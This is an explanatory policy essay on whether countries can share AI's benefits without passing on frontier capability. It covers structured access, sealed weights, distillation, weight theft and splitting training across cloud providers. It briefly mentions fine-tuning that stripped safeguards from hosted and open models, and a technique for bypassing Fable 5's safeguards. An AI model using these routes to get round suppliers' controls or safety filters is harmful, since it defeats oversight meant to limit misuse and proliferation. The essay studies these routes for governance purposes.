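# Can AI's benefits be shared without sharing dangerous capability?

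## What does it mean to give access to AI without giving away the capability?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines international AI benefit sharing, roughly, as the effort to widen other countries' access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence (AI). The paper lists three things a country could share: the resources for building AI systems, access to finished systems, or a portion of the money those systems earn. Some supporters want benefit sharing to help poorer countries' economies grow, or to let those countries shape the technology themselves. Others see it as a bargaining tool, because a state that leads in AI can make access conditional on compliance with safety rules.

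Giving access to AI without giving away the capability can take the form of a bargain in which one side offers the benefits of AI and the other agrees not to build or hold frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one variant, in which the United States slows its own development and China receives the previous generation of American models.

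If the access a supplier offers helps the recipient build a frontier model, the supplier has helped bring about what it wanted to prevent. The success of such an offer therefore depends heavily on separability, the degree to which a form of access delivers AI's benefits without giving the recipient dangerous capability of its own. A chatbot account and a copy of the model behind the chatbot both count as "access to AI", but the account is far more separable.

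### How developers make and run a model

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

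Inference is running a trained model to get answers, which doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, a language or a user, and it usually costs far less than the original training run. Both training and inference use compute, meaning specialised chips and processing time on them.

Application programming interface (API) access lets a customer's software send requests to a model over a network while the provider keeps the weights. Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher".

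The argument that access can be separated from capability starts from the difference between training a model and running it. A hospital that wants help with its paperwork needs the model's answers, which can be sent across a border without the weights.

### Misuse and acquisition

Debates about sharing AI often conflate two dangers. The first is misuse, where the recipient uses the service to cause harm, for instance by having it look for flaws in the software of a neighbour's power grid. The second is acquisition, where the recipient gains the means to build or hold a frontier model itself.

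The difference between access and capability matters most when a customer misuses a model. A provider that catches a customer using its model to write attack code can end that access by closing the account, but this achieves very little if the customer has already trained a good imitation of the model.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the benefit-sharing report of the same title, associate sharing resources with the risk of proliferation and sharing access with the risk of malicious use. This is roughly right, but sharing access can also lead to proliferation, because a customer who receives only answers can still use them to train another model.

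Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) handles the distinction better, and it introduced API-based access as a safety policy. Shevlane proposed that developers stop publishing their systems and instead offer controlled, arm's-length interactions with them, as OpenAI had begun to do with its GPT-3 language model. He contrasted sharing a model as a tool, which lets the owner set terms for each use, with sharing it as information, which nobody can take back.

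Structured access needs two sets of controls. "Use controls" address misuse by governing what people do with the system. "Modification and reproduction controls" address acquisition by stopping people from altering or rebuilding it. A supplier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a heavily filtered model may refuse every question about weapons and still provide thousands of excellent worked solutions in mathematics and programming, which is what a rival developer would want.

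### The levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six release options, from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman observed that more openness makes outside audit and research easier but risks harder to control. Her gradient describes a developer's choice about releasing a system to the public. A bargain between states needs an extra level for local custody, where the weights are held on machines in the recipient's territory. It also has to cover compute and know-how, which a supplier can provide without providing a model.

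| What the supplier provides | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can still see or limit | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, through a fixed application | Help with the tasks the application allows | Questions, answers and available features | All further use |
| API access | A model to build into its own software and services | Requests and their volume; filters, rate limits, account checks | All further use, but not answers the recipient has saved |
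| Hosted fine-tuning | A version adapted to its language, laws or industries | The same, plus the training data the recipient uploads | The adapted version, but not saved answers |
| Sealed weights on local machines | A service close to its users, with data kept at home | Only what the sealed hardware and software report or block | Further use, if the seal holds and the machines need renewed permission |
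| Open weights | Freedom to run, study, alter and copy the model | Nothing on private machines | Nothing |
| Rented compute | Processing time for its own workloads | Customer identity and volume of use | Further processing time, but not models the recipient has trained and saved |
| Chips delivered outright | Processing power under its own control | The first destination, and little afterwards | Nothing, unless the chips contain a control mechanism |
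| Know-how | Training methods and skilled people | Who receives it first | Nothing |

The main dividing line in this table is whether users receive the model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts the model: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

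A licence is a poor substitute for keeping a model's weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that military users adopted Meta's open-weight models despite a licence prohibiting it. Vetting who may download a model helps somewhat, but Solaiman notes that researchers share things within their circles. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later.

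Hosting a model can still leak information about it and allow misuse. Solaiman reports that outsiders used a testing tool on OpenAI's API to work out GPT-3 model sizes that OpenAI had not released. Hosting is an even weaker barrier to misuse when customers can fine-tune the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards of both Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo never left OpenAI. The experiment shows that hosted models can be misused, but it gives little evidence on whether a customer could acquire one.

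Sealed weights are a form of black-box sharing, in which the supplier delivers working equipment but withholds the knowledge needed to reproduce it. The weights can be sealed in a hardware enclave, a protected part of a chip that decrypts and runs the model where the machine's owner cannot read it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a related technique, making models run only on specific hardware so that a leaked copy would be hard to use. A supplier could also rely on law instead of engineering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes giving the weights to a licensed entity in each participating state, which would fine-tune the model and serve it locally. The supplier is then trusting the licensee and its government, and the table's "sealed" row no longer applies.

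Companies keep more control over computing power when they rent it out than when they sell the chips. Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two for the US Department of Commerce in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. A cloud provider can verify who the customer is, see how much processing the customer uses, and cut off access at any moment. Heim and Egan wrote that sellers of exported chips had no way to influence how they were used after delivery, though researchers were working on controls inside the chips themselves.

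### Four routes by which capability leaks

Every level of access produces outputs, so learning from them is the route open to the most recipients. The recipient collects answers, perhaps with the reasoning steps behind them, and trains its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that developers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger system. It also notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it can help a follower catch up but cannot directly advance the frontier.

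Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Thieves could break into the developer's systems, or a recipient could defeat the seal on a local machine. According to the same assessment, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A machine held locally is harder to defend because it sits in a building that the potential attacker may control, and the attacker can work on it for as long as they like.

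Customers can use supplied compute for training instead of inference. The provider can see how much compute a customer uses, which gives some indication of a large training run, but a customer may split the work among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and Egan also raise the possibility that a country could add to its training capacity indirectly, by sending its smaller computing jobs to foreign clouds and freeing its domestic chips for training. By the same logic, even a supplier that sold only inference could add to the recipient's training capacity, if the recipient was using its own chips to serve users.

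The last way access can give away capability is through the recipient's own research. A model that writes code, plans experiments and finds errors is useful to a bank, but also to a laboratory that builds AI. The laboratory doesn't need to copy the model, and no single request need look suspicious, because an engineer repairing a training program asks much the same questions as any other engineer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes preventing the development of AI that can automate restricted research, as a first line of defence. A supplier could forbid AI research in its terms of use, but it would have to recognise that research to enforce the ban, and a broad filter would also block a lot of ordinary software engineering.

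### Measuring separability

Separability is a matter of degree. Three measures capture most of what a supplier would want to know about an offer: how many months behind the supplier the recipient would remain, what it would cost the recipient to catch up, and whether the supplier can reverse the transfer.

Capability lag is the number of months by which the recipient's own models trail the frontier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The relevant measure is how much access changes this lag. If a country would trail by 12 months without an access deal and by seven with one, the deal shortens the supplier's lead by five months.

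The risks and benefits of sharing a trailing-edge model (one that matches what the frontier could do some months or years earlier) depend on what anyone can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. If the shared model is older than the best open-weight alternative, sharing it gives away little capability. It may also benefit the recipient little, since they could have had something comparable for free.

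A lag measured in months depends on continued frontier development, which makes stolen or imitated models go out of date. If an agreement stopped that development everywhere, one successful leak could close the gap for good.

Cost covers the money, chips and skilled people that the recipient would still need. A training method is worth less to a state with few chips than to one with plenty, so two recipients with identical access can pose quite different risks. Distillation may replace part of an expensive training programme with a much cheaper one, so it matters even when the student model remains well behind its teacher.

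Access to a model can be withdrawn and later restored, as a recent case shows. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend access by any foreign national to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which is a misuse problem. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later.

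So a supplier can withdraw a hosted frontier model within hours, but it can't withdraw what customers learned or built in the meantime. A student model trained on the hosted model's outputs keeps working after the API closes. Recipients also notice that they can be cut off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cited the episode as proof that even allied users can lose a frontier model overnight. It predicted a stronger push for nationally controlled models and more reliance on open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts the spread of the capacity to develop AI among the benefits of open weights, but a supplier that offered access as a substitute for that capacity would see its spread as a leak.

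## Which proposed AI agreements depend on this separation?

Proposals for sharing AI depend to very different degrees on whether its benefits can be separated from dangerous capability. Sharing only money doesn't require this separation, because no capability is transferred with the money. The separation matters much more when a country gets access to frontier models in return for closing its own frontier programme, because any request its engineers send could give them dangerous capability.

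Some proposals don't address how to share benefits without sharing dangerous capability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that would limit the computing power behind advanced AI, covers benefits in a single sentence, in which states promise to cooperate in good faith so that the gains from safe AI reach the whole world. It doesn't specify whether states would share money, chips or chatbot accounts, and the dangerous capability that could leak depends on which they share.

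### Paying in money

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to share the financial proceeds of AI. Under the Windfall Clause, an existing proposal, AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or set up a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays the dividends abroad. None of these schemes sends models, chips or training methods to another country, so they separate benefit from capability completely.

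The recipient can still spend the money on AI. Dennis and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the recipient can buy whatever it most needs, including chips and access to models. But buying chips is a separate transaction, so a supplier worried about it can control the sale without changing the payment.

Cash alone doesn't give a country access to AI. A health ministry that receives a dividend still can't use AI for its paperwork unless someone will sell it a model. Dennis and colleagues also warn that money may not satisfy countries that want self-determination and a part in developing AI. Most other proposals therefore offer technology as well, which reintroduces the leakage problem.

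### Access in return for restraint

In the "strategic" case for benefit-sharing, states receive access in return for following safety rules or giving up some AI development. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a version led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and work together to prevent non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them, computing capacity reserved for inference, support for domestic expertise, and cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

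O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a state "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. He wants benefits that are "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", and thinks the whole plan may depend on designing tools that achieve both. The benefits he lists show how hard this is, since a state can lose subsidised access the day it is expelled but its engineers keep the skills they learned under the programme.

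A supplier can make access safer by offering a narrow tool, perhaps for supply chains, instead of a general model. It can also offer a model one to three generations old, filter the answers, slow the service down, or cap the number of copies running at once. Most of these measures also make the offer worth less. Dennis and colleagues see the same problem with leaving out the capabilities that matter most to national security. They write that this might be possible but would be hard in practice, and that "the benefits of such restricted sharing could be limited". They don't estimate how much benefit would remain.

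The safeguards they suggest depend on what the supplier shares. For resources such as chips and data, they mention audits, reporting duties, and cloud providers that check what kind of work a customer is running. For finished systems, they suggest Shevlane's structured access. But these categories overlap because, as they note, a powerful model can also generate synthetic data that developers use in training.

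Leakage could defeat the purpose of the bargain. One reason to share AI's benefits is to make losing an AI race less damaging, so that fewer states feel they have to race. But Dennis and colleagues cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which some kinds of sharing have the opposite effect. A transfer that narrows the gap between a lagging state and the leader improves the lagging state's chance of winning, and may draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

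### Technology transfer alongside non-proliferation

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) proposes a plan to redistribute AI's economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Redistribution is easily compatible with non-proliferation, but technology transfer is compatible only to the extent that the technology's benefits can be separated from its dangerous capabilities.

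The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion piece written ahead of India's February 2026 AI summit, turns the plan into specific requests. ("Global Majority" refers roughly to the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) The paper calls on the summit's signatories to commit to open-weight models, culturally representative datasets and responsible licences. It also suggests patent pools to ease access to important AI techniques.

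Open weights can't be recalled, so this commitment conflicts with non-proliferation unless the models are fairly harmless to begin with. The piece leans towards such models, prioritising "resource-efficient baseline models" and citing N-ATLAS, a multilingual open-source model from Nigeria. Sharing a model like that doesn't give anyone a frontier system. But a general promise of open weights would also cover much stronger models, so it would need an upper limit on capability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also asks for safeguards against the spread of risks and suggests building them into licences, which are weak protection for open weights.

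*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further by proposing "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications across borders, so that developing countries can leapfrog in technological capacity. If the plan worked as intended, recipients would gain the means to build AI as well as use it, so the controls would have to stop that capacity from growing into a frontier programme.

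### Halting the frontier for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement that, unlike the bargains above, would restrict the supplier's own AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban large training runs and the research that advances them, potentially for decades. Members would keep today's AI applications and could go on developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Non-members would lose access to AI chips.

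To encourage states to join, MIRI's companion post proposes that members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and that poorer members would get technical assistance and help with the costs. Compute makes sense as an inducement because anyone can already download some strong models, but a state that has the weights may well lack the chips to run them cheaply. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took more computation to train than the draft agreement would allow.

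The draft reduces the leakage problem by stopping frontier AI development. If no dangerous model exists yet, sharing access to existing models can't give anyone a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues state this condition: "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They accept that the agreement would also have to control inference if a finished model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do a large part of AI research. They say this would require more invasive measures than their framework, which focuses on training.

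That condition has to hold when the agreement starts, and developers have released stronger models since November 2025. When the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it treated the use of two finished models as a danger. If it took that view again, it could hardly sign an agreement that left inference unrestricted.

The MIRI post covers the risk that a state might use the coalition's chips for forbidden training. The coalition would counter this by checking what its clusters are being used for. The post doesn't mention distillation, or anything else a state could learn from using the models. It does address O'Keefe's worry about defectors, by requiring a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and anything else that would help it build superintelligence. This relies on the cooperation of a government that has just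 decided to leave. If that government then raced for superintelligence, the coalition would respond with sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of hardware.

### The view that access and capability separate well enough

CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, advises the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce "demand for sovereign frontier compute". On this view, countries mostly want results from AI, so a government with good AI services in its clinics and tax offices has less reason to pay for a frontier data centre. CNAS also wants safeguards on data centres in the Gulf, so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia don't overtake the American lead in compute.

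Dennis and colleagues give this view some support. They recommend starting immediately with basic digital infrastructure and with narrow applications in areas such as health and farming, which have fewer dangerous uses than general models. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and laying cables to connect them doesn't require sharing a frontier model.

They also point out that the inputs to AI development depend on one another, so a single leaked input usually isn't enough to complete a frontier programme. This is much less reassuring in the case of China, which already has most of the inputs and might need only the one that leaks.

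A supplier can also protect its models so heavily that the benefit disappears. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that companies may restrict API access to stop customers from imitating their models, which could rule out some socially valuable uses. The paper suggests an international body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, to acquire or build AI systems and distribute them to people poorly served by the market. But the Collaborative would face the same tradeoff as the companies, because deeper access would make its models easier to imitate.

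### The view that they separate only for a limited time

Scher and colleagues don't discuss access deals in these terms, but their figures are the best argument that any separation is temporary. As training methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. Their draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and leave runs below 10<sup>22</sup> unmonitored. At that rate, better methods would make up the hundredfold difference in a little over four years, and an unmonitored run could then produce a model as capable as one whose training would break the ban today.

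Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, and MIRI adds that a technical body could tighten the limits immediately when security required it. An ordinary access deal has no such protection, so even if the supplier leaked nothing, the recipient could train a better model on its own chips every year. The deal would have to keep restricting how the recipient uses those chips, and do so more tightly as methods improved.

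How long a deal can delay advanced AI also depends on who is outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They want to use the delay for research into making advanced AI safe, but they doubt that a few years would be enough.

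### The view that the capability is itself the benefit

Some recipients want the ability to build AI, which access to someone else's model doesn't provide. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use its large market to demand frontier capabilities and "the necessary enablers for developing these frontier AI systems locally". The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that states risk dependency and coercion if they adopt foreign AI, and risk falling behind if they don't. It proposes that mid-sized powers pool their compute, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models of their own.

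The best argument for this view is that meeting local needs takes the same inputs as a frontier programme. Dennis and colleagues observe that most leading models work best for English speakers. Developers elsewhere may need to adapt them, or build new ones, for their own languages, crops and diseases, which requires compute, data and skilled people. A supplier that withholds these inputs to prevent proliferation also holds back much of the benefit.

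This is convincing about the kind of inputs but less so about the amount. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that a supplier could provide enough for a Nigerian language model without providing enough for a frontier one. Separation is therefore possible when a recipient wants to adapt AI to its own needs, but not when it wants the competitive frontier model that the Paris Peace Forum recommends, because that is what the supplier is trying to withhold.

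## How much of AI's economic benefit do older, smaller or specialised models deliver?

Dennis and colleagues suggest that a supplier worried about leakage can share older or narrower models and keep its newest ones to itself. If the shared models deliver most of AI's economic benefit, the supplier can share that benefit at little risk. But if the benefit comes mainly from frontier models, recipients will notice that the offer is second-rate and ask for more.

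Much of the everyday work that businesses and governments want from AI doesn't need a frontier model, and the models that can do it get cheaper every year. But recipients can often download such a model already, so they have little reason to give anything up in return for it.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $37.50 per million tokens (fragments of text, usually a word or less). By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 and beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI, which collected these prices, calculates that the price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold each year. For other tests and performance levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will continue.

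The price of a token can fall while the cost of a finished job rises, because newer "reasoning" models write out a lot of working before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then related the logarithm of that cost to the model's score and the date, to estimate how fast the cost of a given score falls. Among the most cost-effective models, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten per year. Better algorithms account for roughly a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest.

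Prices fall fastest for capabilities that were recently impressive. In the same data, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices for broad classes of model fall more slowly than the cost of reaching that top band, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. These figures don't track a fixed level of capability, though, because this year's economy models are usually better than last year's.

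Meanwhile, frontier models are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running them rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and produce longer reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one setting of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. A health ministry with access to both an older model and the newest one could therefore process far more patient records with the older one on the same budget.

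### How soon a comparable model is free to download

Open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. These estimates use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average 2026 lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have scored higher than the leading model.

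Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable ones.

For a supplier worried about misuse, the lag in cyber capability matters more than the average lag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks that test single skills, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older.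 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose cyber capability jumped unusually far in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, the two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, put open models' lag in cyber capability at six to seven months in October 2026.

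These figures all measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an online commentator's analysis, estimates both. It puts Kimi K3 roughly where the American frontier had been 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier, but estimates that the leading Chinese developers would need nearly nine months from Mythos Preview's launch to match that model. The second estimate depends on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on trends that could easily change. It is still the more useful kind of estimate for a supplier that wants to know how long a particular capability will stay exclusive.

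The lag might not stay this short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls distillation the most convincing explanation for how developers with little compute keep up, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and some have changed their minds about this more than once. If these companies stopped, a supplier's older models would be much more attractive.

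### Work that doesn't need the best model

Some of the best evidence that modest models are useful comes from a system that is now very old. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents working for a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies agents could use or ignore. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

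The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% among new and low-skilled agents. The most experienced agents gained very little. This was one job at one company, and a person read every suggestion before a customer did, so the model's mistakes did much less harm. But plenty of other clerical work also lets a person check a model's output before it is used.

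Models of that standard now cost very little to use. According to Epoch AI's price data, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, a small open-weight Llama model from Meta that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost eight cents per million tokens.

Smaller versions of current models can also be good enough. Epoch AI cites head-to-head comparisons in which people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. That figure overstates how similar the two models are, because casual users seldom ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference. The "mini" models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

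Specialised models separate benefit from dangerous capability most clearly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, which helps biologists study diseases and look for drugs. The company's GraphCast produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single machine. Neither model can write code for cyberattacks or help an engineer train a chatbot. Withholding them would also have little lasting effect. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

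A narrow model can still be dangerous, since software that designs new proteins could help someone design a toxin. Narrow models also depend on other systems to be useful. A weather model needs measurements from satellites and ground stations, and a farmer needs some way to receive the forecast.

On this evidence, older, smaller and specialised models can deliver most of the available benefit in customer support, translation, routine record-keeping in clinics and tax offices, basic tutoring, and weather forecasts for farming. Countries with little AI infrastructure have a lot to gain from these uses, and suppliers take on little risk by providing models for them.

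### What customers pay for

Customers spend most of their AI budgets on closed models. Vercel, which hosts web applications, routes its customers' requests to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026 open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens but less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending. Vercel's customers therefore paid at least 13 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open-weight ones.

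Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models through one interface. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for close to 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue, according to MIT Sloan. OpenRouter carries only about 1% of the market, and its users are unusually willing to try open models, so the closed share elsewhere was probably higher.

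Open-weight models seem to be gaining share, though estimates vary widely. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, includes an OpenRouter snapshot in which they handled 69.1% of tokens. That is far above the 29% on Vercel, probably because the two services have different customers. In all these figures, models are grouped by whether their weights are public, which is a poor proxy for age or size because small, cheap closed models are counted with frontier ones.

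Spending measures what customers pay rather than how much they benefit, so these spending patterns don't prove that frontier models deliver most of the benefit. If a cheap model drafts a letter as well as an expensive one, the user gets the same benefit for much less money. If the price of an old capability fell tenfold, its share of spending would shrink even if people used it just as much.

Habit also explains some of the spending on closed models. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, which quotes MIT Sloan, reports that open models achieve about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers would save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever that made sense. Either many businesses are overpaying, or they value things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability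 and support. In both cases, what a business gets from AI depends on more than the quality of the model.

But customers do seem to want better models when they can afford them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that no single model dominated across uses and that demand for intelligence varied widely between applications. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the research, which shows businesses upgrading as prices fell. The median intelligence score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A talk abstract from the same project, Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, adds that the average price customers paid stayed roughly flat, so they were spending the savings on better models.

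Businesses in a recipient country would probably react the same way, welcoming an old model at first but growing dissatisfied with it within a year or two.

### Long tasks and competition

On some tasks, a model is of no use until it can finish the whole job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 13% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time will finish about 82%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but only the second could run a software project with little supervision. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration, but such tasks still require a minimum level of reliability.

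AISI's cyber tests show a similar pattern. Attacking one simulated network, "The Last Ones", involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although the two had performed about equally on short tasks. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

Commercial experience also suggests that some of AI's economic benefits appear only above a threshold of capability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for "any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but they describe GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from mid-2026, as capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. If they're right, a fixed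 capability ceiling at R1's level would have excluded one of the most profitable uses of AI so far, while a ceiling at Kimi K3's level would have allowed much of it.

In other work, the value of a model depends on which models competitors have. A software exporter limited to last year's models has to compete with foreign companies that use this year's. The same probably applies to trading firms and to lawyers in a dispute, whose opponents may have better models.

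Cyber defence is the hardest case for a supplier. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and AISI describes this lag as a period in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A country that receives only older models misses that opportunity. But a supplier can't easily share the defensive benefit alone, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

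Long software projects, advanced research and cyber defence need models at or near the frontier, and these are also the uses that worry suppliers most.

### A fixed ceiling or a rolling delay

A supplier that shares older models has to define "older". A fixed ceiling lets the recipient use any model up to a level of capability that never rises. A rolling delay lets the recipient use whatever was at the frontier a set number of months ago.

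OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI when it came out in August 2025, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167 in September 2026. The table compares a 13-month delay with a ceiling at GPT-5's level. Its figures from October 2027 onwards illustrate what would happen if the frontier kept gaining 17 points every 13 months, and are not a forecast.

| Date | Frontier score | Shared under a 13-month delay | Shared under a ceiling of 150 |
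|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 167 | 150 (17 behind) | 150 (17 behind) |
| October 2027 | about 184 | 167 (17 behind) | 150 (34 behind) |
| November 2028 | about 201 | about 184 (17 behind) | 150 (51 behind) |

The two designs start out the same. Under the delay, the recipient stays a fixed time behind the frontier, but in October 2027 it receives a model with Astra's capabilities. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the top level of its risk scale. A simple delay eventually passes on every dangerous capability because it restricts models only by age.

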